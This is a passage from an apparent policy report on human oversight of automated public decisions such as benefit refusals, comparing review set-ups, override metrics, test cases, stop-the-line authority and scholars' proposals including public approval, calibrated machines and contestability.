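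| Involved interaction | The software puts questions to *h* and recalculates after the answers | Confirms whose wages are on the record, then judges the reason for a late claim, and so on |

In computation theory terms, the software in trivial monitoring computes a total function, meaning it produces a result for every input without human help. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, where the software turns the whole problem into one question for a person, whose answer is the result. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, where the software can query the person any number of times as it runs.

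Under this model, a question counts only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. An official might click "confirm" on three screens before the software refuses the claim, but if the official can only confirm or stop the process, this is still trivial monitoring. The model can therefore reveal involvement that looks substantial but does not affect the result.

Chiodo and colleagues read the GDPR as generally ruling out trivial monitoring for significant decisions but accepting endpoint action. They would prefer the law to encourage involved interaction. In such an interaction, each question tells the official something about what the software is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones.

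But a longer exchange makes it harder to assign responsibility. With endpoint action, the official makes one visible choice, although the analysis behind it may be opaque. With involved interaction, an investigator can read every question and answer but may be unable to tell which ones led to the wrongful refusal. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

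Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" seems too strong. The mathematics defines the set-ups, but the trade-off rests on a separate argument about how people and software affect each other. An agency that kept the right version of the software could rerun a claim with one answer changed. If the official had answered five yes-or-no questions, there would be at most 32 combinations to test. These tests would often identify the answer that mattered, but not always, because a changed answer might lead to a question the official never considered.

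Endpoint action can also make responsibility look clearer than it is. The official who chose "refuse" is easy to identify, but may be the moral crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the person a scapegoat, whichever set-up the agency uses.

When nobody can separate the causes, they look to British asbestos litigation. Workers with mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, often could not prove which of several employers had exposed them to the fibres that caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed this so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer. Parliament's rule would suit a benefits claimant better, because she could recover her full loss from the agency, which could then argue with its supplier about their shares.

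### Records of the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues propose that agencies make the whole decision process "reviewable" by keeping suitable records at every stage. They take the idea from English administrative law, where judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision, not whether they would have made the same one. A court can often do this without understanding how a model works internally. For example, it can check whether an agency relied on irrelevant information by looking at the factors the designers selected, the training data and the information used in the case.

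| Stage | Records the benefits agency might keep | What they could show about the wrong wages |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, legal advice, impact assessment and contract | Whether anyone considered false matches, and whether the supplier must help investigate them |
| Model building | Data sources, design choices and test results | Whether anyone measured how often the software matched the wrong person |
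| Decision-making | The data, software version, score, official's screen and reasons | Where the wages came from and whether the official could see this |
| Investigation | Audits, corrections and disclosures | Whether the agency already knew about the fault |

The records must show what happened, because practice often differs from the manual. If the manual allows 10 minutes for a review but the system's log shows that it took 72 seconds, responsibility shifts from the official towards the manager. In the Dutch case, a record of what officials saw would have shown that they received a risk score with no reason given. For Robodebt, the most useful records would have come from commissioning, when people put aside doubts about whether the scheme was legal.

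Cobbe and colleagues warn that if agencies keep everything, the huge records can bury important facts and expose sensitive information about the people concerned. They suggest that agencies work out who is likely to need an account of a decision and keep information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to them. A tribunal might need the source of one wage figure, while an auditor might need the error rate for all 100,000 claims.

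The framework does not prescribe exactly what to record, which leaves agencies a lot of freedom. An agency that would rather not know about its errors could keep many harmless documents and few useful ones. Cobbe and colleagues accept that transparency achieves little unless someone also has the power to act on it. Still, the records they propose can protect a reviewer from unfair blame, reveal the designers' choices and stop the supplier from being the only one who knows how the system works.

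### Is it enough that the public body stays liable?

A government lawyer might reply that there is no accountability gap because the public body remains legally responsible, whatever its officials and software did. This does settle some important questions. The claimant knows whom to challenge and does not have to prove whether the official or the software made the mistake. The agency cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its supplier.

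Courts can also review decisions in which technology played only a part. Daly describes *Barre v Canada*, in which two women lost their refugee status after officials compared their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The women argued that the comparisons probably came from facial recognition software, which is known to misidentify Black women. In 2022 the Federal Court set the decision aside, mainly because the decision-maker had given inadequate reasons for not looking into their argument.

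But liability helps only people who know that something went wrong and can challenge it. If the benefits agency wrongly refuses 120 claims a year and one claimant in twenty appeals, six people may get their money and the other 114 will not. If a case reaches court, Daly notes, judges usually work from the information the decision-maker had, which may contain little about the software. A claimant who wins may still get no compensation for the rent they could not pay in the meantime.

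Robodebt's victims eventually received money through legal action against the government. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that rested wholly or partly on averaging. In September 2025, after the royal commission had uncovered more about what officials knew, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Public funds covered both settlements, so the people who had designed the scheme did not pay. That is reasonable if the aim is to ensure that victims are paid, but discipline and political accountability then require other processes.

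Being liable also did not lead the department to correct the scheme when it began to lose cases. Tribunal members ruled against averaging as early as 2017, but the department could accept defeat in one case and keep using the method in others. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. Holmes therefore recommended that significant decisions go to senior officials and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

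One of those tribunal members, the law professor Terry Carney, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since the scandal protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, though nobody has yet tested this. He thinks they do little about the more powerful structural causes.

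## How can an agency make human review more effective?

An agency controls many of the conditions that lead reviewers to miss mistakes, including what they see on screen, how long they have and what happens to them if they disagree with the system. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) recommend changes to all of these for American benefit programmes. They wrote the report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights organisation, and a group of benefits advocates, after a workshop with officials, technical experts and benefit recipients. They say that existing research does not show which techniques work best in benefits. An agency therefore has to measure for itself whether a change helps.

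### Why the override rate says little

The override rate is the share of the system's outputs that officials reverse. Suppose 1,200 of the benefits agency's 12,000 flags a year are wrong, and officials reverse 300 of those along with 108 correct ones. They have reversed 408 flags, an override rate of 3.4 per cent, but have caught only a quarter of the mistakes, so 900 people who qualify are still refused.

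The same 3.4 per cent could come from officials who choose at random, or from excellent officials working with better software.

| Officials | Wrong flags | Wrong flags reversed | Correct flags reversed | Override rate | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a quarter of the mistakes | 1,200 | 300 | 108 | 3.4% | 900 |
| Reverse flags at random | 1,200 | 41 | 367 | 3.4% | 1,159 |
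| Catch every mistake by a more accurate system | 408 | 408 | 0 | 3.4% | 0 |

A change in the reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls, the supplier may have fixed a fault, or officials may have stopped reading the files. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff investigate any sudden drop. Setting a target would be a mistake, because officials told to reverse at least 5 per cent of flags could do so without finding any errors.

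The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests measuring how many errors reviewers detect as well as how often they override. To count detected errors, the agency has to know which flags were wrong. It could ask experts to re-examine a random sample of the refusals that officials confirmed. A 10 per cent sample would contain about 1,160 files. At an hour each, re-examining them would take more than half as long as all the original reviews. The experts would find about 90 wrong refusals, and the agency could then pay those claimants.

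### Test cases with known answers

A cheaper way to measure how often officials catch errors is to mix invented claims into their ordinary work. The agency might prepare 200 claims that have been wrongly flagged, for example because the record includes another person's wages, and count how many the officials catch. If they catch 50, the estimated detection rate is 25 per cent.

Another 200 cases would give a slightly different result by chance. For a detection rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 3 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is roughly twice that, so the true rate probably lies between 19 and 31 per cent. At those rates, between about 830 and 970 of the 1,200 wrong flags would end in wrong refusals that stand.

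If officials catch the mistake in 25 per cent of 200 test cases, the result is precise enough to show that they miss most mistakes, but not to detect a small improvement. Suppose the agency trains the officials, tests them on another 200 cases and finds that they now catch 30 per cent. The margin of error for the change is about 9 points, so a rise of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The agency also cannot fairly rank individual officials from these results. If five officials reviewed 40 cases each, the margin of error for each official's score would be about 13 points.

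The test also needs claims that the system flagged correctly, because otherwise an official who reversed every flag would get a perfect score. If 200 of these were added, the officials would spend about 67 hours on the whole test, and someone would have to write the cases and check the answers.

Officials may recognise the test cases because invented claimants can have implausible addresses, the same error can recur across cases, or colleagues can tell them about the tests. Anyone who suspects a test will probably take more care than usual, which makes the detection rate higher than it would be in ordinary work. Basing the cases on old files would make them more realistic, but the agency would have to remove details that identify the real claimants.

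Attributing somebody else's wages to a claimant is a clear mistake, but experienced officials may disagree about whether a hospital stay excuses a late claim. The agency could have three of them decide each test case separately and keep only the cases on which they agree. This would leave out the hardest judgements, so the results would provide little evidence of how well officials make them. The test answers also depend on the agency's understanding of the law. If its software applies the wrong income limit and nobody has noticed, an official who applies the same limit will pass the test.

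Testing must not harm applicants. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only when this won't affect individuals or make the operators perform worse. The agency should therefore never put a false flag on a real claim, even if it plans to remove the flag later. Test claims must not trigger letters or payments, change anyone's record or become training data for the model. The agency also has to pay for the extra 67 hours, or about 400 real claimants will wait longer.

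### Recording overrides in Canada

An agency can learn more from why reviewers override automated decisions than from how often they do, because the reasons can point to a common cause, such as a faulty wage file.

Canada's 2023 directive did not require departments to record overrides. The government's November 2024 draft would have required them to record and act on overrides, client complaints and unexpected impacts. Including complaints is sensible because they can reveal mistakes reviewers missed.

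Guidance since the June 2025 amendment suggests, but does not establish, that the Government of Canada adopted the override duty. The government's summary of the amendment does not mention overrides, but other parts of the draft did take effect. Its page on the impact assessment now tells departments to approve each updated assessment as well as complete it, and refers to a second reporting requirement that first appeared in the draft. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also lists the peer review rule as subsection 6.3.7. The rule was 6.3.5 in 2023, so the amendment apparently added two subsections before it. The override duty may well be one of them, but the numbering does not show what they require.

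### What the official sees, and when

An agency can limit the software's influence by having officials judge a claim before they see its score. An official reads the file, records a provisional decision with a short reason, and only then sees the system's output. If the two conflict, the official reconsiders the claim. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a study in which wrong algorithmic output swayed people less when they saw it after making their own judgement. This evidence is more direct than the evidence for most of the other measures, but it comes from only one study.

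At the benefits agency, hiding the score would not hide the system's recommendation, because officials receive only claims that the system has flagged for refusal. The agency would also have to mix in claims that the system approved. Using the 10 per cent sample of approvals described earlier would do this and also check the approvals, and it would take about 1,500 more hours a year.

Deciding first also keeps officials in practice. The EDPS suggests periodically testing how well they decide without the software, which would show whether they are losing the skill.

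When officials do see the output, they need something in it that they can check. They can't check a score of 0.83 on its own. A note that the claimant's income is over the limit, based on wages matched only by name and date of birth, shows them which entry may be wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to see which factors counted and how heavily, along with the system's confidence level and what it means. They also want staff to have the claimant's original information, not just the system's interpretation of it.

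Showing reviewers the system's confidence score can mislead them, because the score may be high even when a claim includes another person's wages. A warning that the claimant's address differs from the one in the employer's file would be more useful. The agency should also check whether the confidence scores are accurate. About 90 of every 100 flags shown as 90 per cent certain should turn out to be right.

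Better screens cost money mostly to design and test, but officials also need time to read them. One more minute per flagged claim adds 200 hours a year. According to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, people struggle to interpret algorithmic advice even with training, and unnecessary explanations can do harm. The agency could give two groups of officials different versions of the screen and compare how many errors each group finds in test cases, although it would need several hundred cases to detect a modest difference.

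### Time, authority and training

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks for people who handle high-stakes or distressing cases. At 10 minutes a claim, an official with a seven-hour shift would have a limit of 42 claims. The limit matters most when the number of flags grows. If managers lowered the threshold and flags rose to 20,000 a year, the limit would prevent them from cutting each review to 6 minutes. But 8,000 claimants would be left waiting unless managers hired more staff.

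Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider deciding in the claimant's favour when they cannot provide oversight in time. Whether this makes sense depends on the claims. In the earlier figures, about nine in ten of the 8,000 extra flags were on people who qualified, so paying those claims would usually be right, but nine in ten of the original 12,000 flags were on people who did not qualify. The agency could therefore pay the lowest-scoring flagged claims first, and should decide in advance whether it will ever ask for the money back.

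Giving reviewers more time does not guarantee that they will check more carefully. The Los Angeles caseworkers could have taken longer to check the chatbot's suggestions but mostly did not. Doubling reviews to 20 minutes would add 2,000 hours of work a year for the benefits agency, so it should try longer reviews on part of the caseload first. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to account for the cost of oversight before they adopt a system, because that cost will probably offset some of the savings they hope for.

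Officials also need to be able to disagree with the system without being penalized. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to specify whether staff may replace the system's result or only adjust it within a margin, and to stop rewarding speed. The EDPS adds that the job description should mention the power to override and that the override button should be easy to reach. People correct fewer mistakes when corrections take extra work, so the agency should also require the same effort to confirm a flag as to reverse it. For example, it could ask for a one-sentence reason in both cases, which might take half a minute per decision, or 100 hours a year.

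An agency can protect officials from penalties for overrides and still monitor those overrides. Officials may reverse correct flags, or give some groups the benefit of the doubt more readily than others. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore recommend tracking when and how staff intervene, with enough data to reveal unfair patterns. A manager can discuss a doubtful override with an official without counting it against them.

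Training probably works better when it covers specific faults than when it warns about bias in general. The warning in the European hiring and lending experiment had no noticeable effect. The EDPS recommends exercises based on the system's known failures, which would at least show officials where to look. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also advise trainers against phrases such as "the computer has a mind of its own", because staff may mistake a system that is hard to understand for one that is smarter than they are. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows what training works best.

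In its 2023 directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat linked training to a system's impact level. Level II required only documentation, level III added courses that staff had to complete, and level IV required recurring courses and a way to verify completion. But completing a course doesn't prove that officials catch more errors. Two days of training for five officials takes 70 hours, enough to review 420 claims, so testing officials on sample cases before and after is worth the effort. Later software changes can also make the training out of date.

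### A second reviewer

For decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people, the EDPS recommends that at least two people review the case independently, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements. The procedure can matter more than having a second reviewer.

Suppose two officials examine every flagged claim at the benefits agency. Each catches a quarter of the wrong flags and mistakenly reverses 1 per cent of the correct ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a wrong flag is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, so at least one of them catches 525 of the 1,200 wrong flags. If the agency required both to agree before reversing a flag, it would correct only 75, fewer than the 300 that one official catches alone.

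The agency could instead send disagreements to a senior official. There would be about 660, of which 450 would involve wrong flags and the rest correct ones. If the senior official spent an hour on each and always decided correctly, the agency would correct 525 mistakes. The second reviews and the senior official's reviews would add about 2,660 hours, or 12 hours for each of the 225 additional mistakes found, compared with about 7 hours for each mistake the first reviewer finds.

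Even this is probably optimistic, because the two officials' errors are unlikely to be independent. If the file doesn't show where the wages came from, both will tend to miss the same mistake. The second official may also defer to the first, unless the agency hides the first decision. The agency would do better to reserve second reviews for claims where a wrong refusal would do the most damage, such as those from people with no other income.

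### Stopping the system when errors cluster

Some faults affect many people at once, and reviewing claims one by one is a slow way to find them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend dashboards that show senior staff unusual patterns, such as a surge of notices about one issue. The EDPS would give the people who supervise a system "stop-the-line" authority, so that they could halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspected a systemic fault.

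An agency that relies on overrides to detect faults may react late, because officials may miss most wrong flags. At the benefits agency, they catch only a quarter, and their 408 reversals a year come to about 8 a week. The agency might investigate any week with 17 or more reversals, since chance alone would produce that many only about once in six years if reversals occurred independently. A new fault that wrongly flagged 40 more people every week would add only about 10 reversals, just enough to reach that trigger, while the other 30 people were refused each week. Counting flags by data source would help, because the agency could see a rise in flags from one wage file even if no official had reversed any of them.

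Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that when software matches records across databases, benefit recipients are better placed than staff to see that a record is not theirs. Recipients' advisers may see the same mistake in several cases. The report recommends giving recipients a formal part in oversight, with at least the power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. It also recommends that agencies pay recipients for this work, without counting the payment when assessing whether they still qualify for benefits.

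Stopping the system halts all claims if the agency has no other way to process them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to be able to switch efficiently to a process without AI. The benefits agency would need about eight full-time staff to review every claim this way. An agency that cut its staff when it bought the software could not keep this up for long. It might have to hold only the claims that depend on the suspect file and let the rest go through.

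Whoever stops the system also has to get the underlying problem fixed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue, for example, that if software regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should correct the software instead of expecting caseworkers to adjust each decision. The EDPS goes further and says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its faults are fixed.

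At the benefits agency, better data matching might prevent more wrong refusals than any of the changes to review. If it removed 400 of the 1,200 wrong flags, and officials still caught only a quarter of the rest, wrong refusals would fall from 900 to 600. To get the same result through review alone, officials would have to catch half of all wrong flags.

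## Should other safeguards replace case-by-case human review?

The benefits agency's officials spend 2,000 hours a year checking flagged claims. The agency could instead spend that time testing the software, correcting its data or helping claimants challenge refusals. Several legal scholars think governments should rely mainly on measures like these. Others defend the official's role for reasons largely unrelated to catching mistakes.

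### Public approval before the system starts

Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight. People cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have rejected. In Detroit, for example, the police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on sloppy detectives, although he had admitted that the facial recognition system behind it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

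Green's main legal example is *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. In his view, if the court did not trust the tool, it should have barred judges from using it until it was better.

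He accepts that research may improve human oversight, but doubts it would be enough. Governments adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Even perfect oversight would not answer every objection. If facial recognition in public places is wrong in principle, having officers catch every false match only makes it harder to oppose.

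Green proposes a two-stage process for high-stakes systems. In the first stage, the agency must justify the system in writing. It must first show that the system does not cross a "red line", a use that would be unacceptable however accurate the system was. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests, given the stakes.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
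|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide; the algorithm may help if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide; the algorithm may help if research shows a benefit |

At the benefits agency, well-tested software could apply the income limit, but officials would judge whether a claimant had a good reason for filing late. If officials and software will work together, the agency must test them together before launch. Green would first test laypeople in a laboratory, because such experiments are quick, and then the staff who will use the system. Unless the evidence shows otherwise, the agency should assume that oversight will not work.

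In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like the "notice and comment" process, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must respond to them.

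This process would address choices that officials reviewing individual cases cannot. If the benefits agency's managers wanted to lower the score that triggers a flag, they might have to publicly disclose that most of the 8,000 extra flags would fall on people who qualify.

Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, is sceptical of new procedures like these. He argues that automation corrects errors as well as causing them, so making it harder to adopt also delays improvements. In his view, many calls for public participation are vaguer versions of notice and comment, and extra procedure can weaken a government that is already too cautious. Well-funded groups also exploit such procedures more easily than poor groups do. He would rather adapt ordinary administrative law to the new tools.

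These objections seem stronger against the second stage, public approval, than against the first, testing. The test with 400 invented claims described earlier would take officials about 67 hours, which is little time to spend finding out whether their other 2,000 hours do any good. Public approval takes longer, and a majority may approve a system that treats a small group badly. Neither stage would reveal that one claimant's record contains somebody else's wages, so she would still need a way to get her case corrected.

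### A right to a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq finds no general justification for such a right. Accuracy does not justify one, because software often makes fewer errors than people at tasks that both can do. The value of taking part in a decision does not either. Even criminal defendants mostly take part through a lawyer, which suggests to Huq that the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement.

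He gives an example of how a preference for human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to relying on human judgment and found defective pipes far less often.

Huq would not use machines for decisions with too little data, questions about what caused something, or decisions with an ethical component. Where machines are suitable, he tentatively proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, this would require a tool that meets common industry standards and does not rely on flawed training data. He leaves the requirements of due process, privacy and equality to later work.

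In statistics, calibration means only that stated probabilities match actual results, so about 90% of claimants given a 0.9 probability of being ineligible should be ineligible. On the earlier figures, about 11,700 of the agency's 100,000 claimants are ineligible, so software that gave every claimant a score of 0.117 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the agency decide any claim.

Calibrated scores can also burden one group far more than another. Suppose the software gives each claim one of two scores, and both scores are accurate for self-employed people and for employees.

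| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged, with a score of 0.9 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Flagged but eligible | 300 | 50 |
| Not flagged, with a score of 0.01 | 7,000 | 9,500 |
| All eligible claimants | 7,230 | 9,455 |
| Share of eligible claimants wrongly flagged | 4.1% | 0.5% |

A self-employed person who qualifies is about eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an employee who qualifies, even though a score of 0.9 means the same thing for both. This happens because a larger share of self-employed claimants are ineligible. Huq cites mathematical proofs that a tool generally cannot equalise all the common measures of error between groups. He treats this as a question of equity rather than accuracy, and notes that returning decisions to human officials would not solve it, since their errors can be just as uneven and more numerous.

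Calibration also depends on what the agency counts as the right answer. Scores that match officials' past refusals may repeat those officials' mistakes. A claimant who learns that nine in ten flags are correct still does not know whether hers is. She would also need data on thousands of other claims to prove that the system was badly calibrated, so an auditor or regulator is probably better placed to enforce Huq's right.

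### Compared with which officials?

In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) object to comparing software with an ideal official. Real officials get tired, favour information that fits what they already believe and may treat people differently because of their race. US social security disability decisions vary markedly between officials. Having officials decide in groups does not necessarily help, because groups can exaggerate their members' biases and suppress dissent.

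Coglianese and Lai ask whether a tool improves on what the agency does now. If people wait hours on the phone to speak to someone, even an imperfect chatbot may serve them better. Software may also be easier to correct, because the agency can fix one program instead of retraining hundreds of people.

Under one proposal, an agency should automate decisions only if it has enough money and expertise, a goal it can state mathematically, plenty of data, and data that fit the people the system will judge. If it meets these conditions, it should compare the system with current practice on how well each does the task, how each treats the people directly affected, and how each affects society more widely.

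Coglianese and Lai see no intrinsic barrier in American law to government decisions made without a human in the loop. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, the procedure that due process requires depends on the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. A system that made fewer mistakes at a lower cost would probably pass this test. They suggest that due process might one day even require governments to use algorithms.

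Software should be compared with real officials, but an agency can still choose the wrong ones. If a benefits agency's officials miss mistakes because they have only 10 minutes per claim, the agency should also compare the software with officials who have 30 minutes. As Green notes, an agency can reject an algorithm and still make other changes.

Average error rates can also hide how errors are distributed. Careless officials tend to make scattered mistakes, while a software fault may affect everyone in the same situation until someone finds it. Some decisions, such as whether to accept a late claim, have no single right answer against which to measure errors. Coglianese and Lai accept that an algorithm cannot be used to pursue a vague goal such as fairness until someone defines it precisely.

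### Notice and a usable challenge

American law traditionally gives people a hearing when an agency decides their case, and a chance to comment when it makes a general rule. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argues that automated systems both decide cases and make rules without these safeguards, because programmers can change a rule while coding it. For example, Colorado's benefits system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Neither federal nor state law allowed these limits.

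Citron wants every system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, so the agency can explain a refusal. Hearing officers would receive training about automation bias and have to explain in detail how far they relied on the system. Agencies would publish the source code, with exceptions for areas such as airline security. Independent policy experts would write test cases for agencies to run before launch and whenever the policy changed.

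She also argues that the *Mathews* test undervalues challenges to software. Suppose a fault in the benefits agency's system has cost the claimant $2,000, and an expert would charge $60,000 to examine the system. The examination looks far too expensive for one claim. But if the same fault has cost 100 other people $2,000 each, finding it would recover about $200,000.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates to make 17 recommendations in *Challenging the Machine* for contestability, which they define as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. They recommend that agencies tell people when software played a part in a decision and what they would need to show to contest it. An agency should be able to reproduce the decision from the same inputs, and suppliers should not be able to block a challenge by claiming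 trade secrecy. Agencies should also plan an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system that proves too hard to contest.

One of the most useful recommendations is that the software's criteria must never replace those in the law. If a statute provides care that is a "medical necessity", a patient must be able to rely on facts that the software did not use. The recommendations also cover software that only advises, because a score can in effect determine the decision, as the EU Court of Justice recognised in SCHUFA.

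The group wanted binding federal standards that built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Appeals can reveal shared faults even if few people make them. Suppose a faulty wage file causes 60 wrongful refusals at the benefits agency, and each claimant independently has a 5 per cent chance of appealing. The chance that at least one appeals is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the agency looked for the same fault in other files after every successful appeal, a single appeal could help all 60 people. An error that affects only one claimant would have just a 5 per cent chance of being found this way.

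Like legal liability, a right to challenge a decision helps only people who can use it. Landau and colleagues acknowledge that many people cannot afford a lawyer, that free legal services have little capacity and that appealing takes time away from work or family care. People who do appeal may go without money while they wait unless the agency keeps paying them.

A challenge to an automated decision still requires human judgement. Like other reviewers, the hearing officer Citron describes may trust the computer too much, but the officer has the advantage of hearing from the claimant.

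### Does an agency that automates keep its authority?

American legislatures give agencies wide powers partly because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) ask what remains of this justification when an agency hands its judgement to software its staff do not understand.

In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and a judge stopped them from using it. Calo and Citron argue that if an agency contributes no expertise or discretion of its own, Congress could just as well hire the software company directly.

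Better notice and appeals would not fully answer this argument, because an agency could explain every refusal and hear every appeal on time but still lack the knowledge that was the reason for giving it power.

Calo and Citron acknowledge that the systems people have challenged in court may be unusually bad, though many similar ones may have gone unchallenged. They accept that officials could, in theory, become experts in their software and design it to leave room for discretion. They blame years of underfunding for pushing agencies towards automation. They want agencies to adopt technology that adds to their abilities, such as a system that helped the police department in Charlotte, North Carolina, identify officers at risk of misconduct so that it could intervene early.

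Coglianese and Lai come close to the opposite conclusion. They think automation may make an agency more accountable because an algorithm needs a precisely stated goal. Their argument is convincing if the agency chose the goal and can defend it, which Arkansas could not do. The argument from lost expertise is also weaker where a legislature has authorised automation for decisions that involve no discretion, as Finland's has.

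Having an official sign every decision would not have restored the expertise Arkansas had lost unless that official understood people's care needs as the nurses did. Calo and Citron's argument therefore supports keeping people in the agency who know the subject and the software, but it does not show that one of them must decide every case.

### What a person adds besides accuracy

Suppose the benefits agency's software made no more mistakes than its best officials. There would still be reasons to want a person to decide.

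Discretion involves choosing what should count, as well as predicting an outcome. An official who meets a kind of hardship that nobody foresaw can accept it as a good reason for a late claim. Huq agrees that human decisions can keep the law open to change in this way, whereas a machine-learned tool usually needs a fully specified goal. But he thinks other institutions could also keep the law open to change. For instance, an appeals body could recognise the new hardship and tell the agency to change its rules.

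Mercy means treating someone more gently than the rules normally require, as when an official uses a legal power to waive a valid debt because repayment would leave a family without heating. The waiver does not correct an error, and an assessment based only on the debt's validity might count it as a mistake. But the family's heating then depends on which official handles the case, and officials may be kinder to people they find sympathetic. A written hardship rule would be fairer in that respect, but it can cover only the hardships its drafters thought of.

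People may also be owed reasons from someone who has thought about their case. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in unemployment benefit appeals. The software would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling for a human referee to sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A one-hour hearing produces roughly 9,000 words of transcript, which would take most people more than half an hour to read. A referee who spent five minutes on the ruling could hardly weigh everything the claimant said, however good the drafted reasons were.

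Pasquale finds support for his view in an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*. A government minister had to consider people's representations about land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary. The court held that the statute required him to apply his own mind to the issues. Staff could help him find out what people had said, but he could not just adopt their assessment of it.

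Pasquale also argues that generative AI only predicts words and cannot appreciate what a refusal would mean to someone. The legal argument seems stronger because it does not depend on what AI can do. Even if the software reasons well, the minister has not considered the case. But a duty to think is hard to enforce. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who considers "thoughtfulness audits" and doubts that auditors could easily define rubber-stamping or verify that it had happened.

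Pasquale makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing a fishing licence, if applicants can appeal to a person without much delay. He thinks such decisions are relatively rare, but the scale of automation at Finnish Customs suggests that routine ones may be very common.

However accurate the software is, it also matters that an official has to answer for the decision, because that official can refuse to follow an instruction that seems unlawful. Green replies that agencies use this accountability to shift blame onto junior staff, who become the moral crumple zone described earlier.

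Human involvement also limits how often a government can use its power. Huq notes that relying only on machines makes each additional use of that power cheaper. Robodebt could not have reached its planned scale if an official had needed to investigate each case. Requiring human decisions would also delay payments, so this argument supports them much more for debts and refusals than for approvals.

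Some claimants may prefer dealing with a machine to dealing with a person. Huq suggests that people who feel judged when they ask for welfare might find an automated process less humiliating. An agency could test this by asking its claimants.

### Facts, values and combinations

Much of the disagreement is about facts that agencies could investigate, but each dispute also involves a choice that no experiment can make.

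| Dispute | What evidence could show | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials oversee the system? | How many mistakes they correct and introduce | How much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment |
| Does software decide better than officials? | Error rates on the same claims, including for officials with more time | How much consistency to give up for individual treatment |
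| Are notice and appeals enough? | How many wrongly refused people appeal and win | Whether claimants should have to find the agency's mistakes |
| Does automation cost an agency its authority? | Whether staff can explain and correct the system | How much expertise an agency needs to justify its power |
| Must a person supply the reasons? | Whether claimants trust a person's reasons more | Whether the state owes them a person's attention anyway |

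Like Coglianese and Lai, Green would let reliable software make decisions that need little discretion, and wants evidence that a new system improves on the old one. The main difference is whom they trust to make that judgement. Green wants public approval in advance, while Coglianese and Lai leave more to responsible administrators. Better evidence about error rates would probably not persuade Pasquale, because he objects even to correct rulings if nobody has thought about them.

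Agencies can combine many of these safeguards because they apply at different stages. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, argue that human intervention will not work without wider "human governance". They want organisations to check whether reviewers can intervene meaningfully, both before introducing human review and throughout the system's life. Organisations would do this through the data protection impact assessment, a GDPR procedure for examining risky uses of personal data. They would then have to justify their human review instead of assuming it is a sufficient safeguard.

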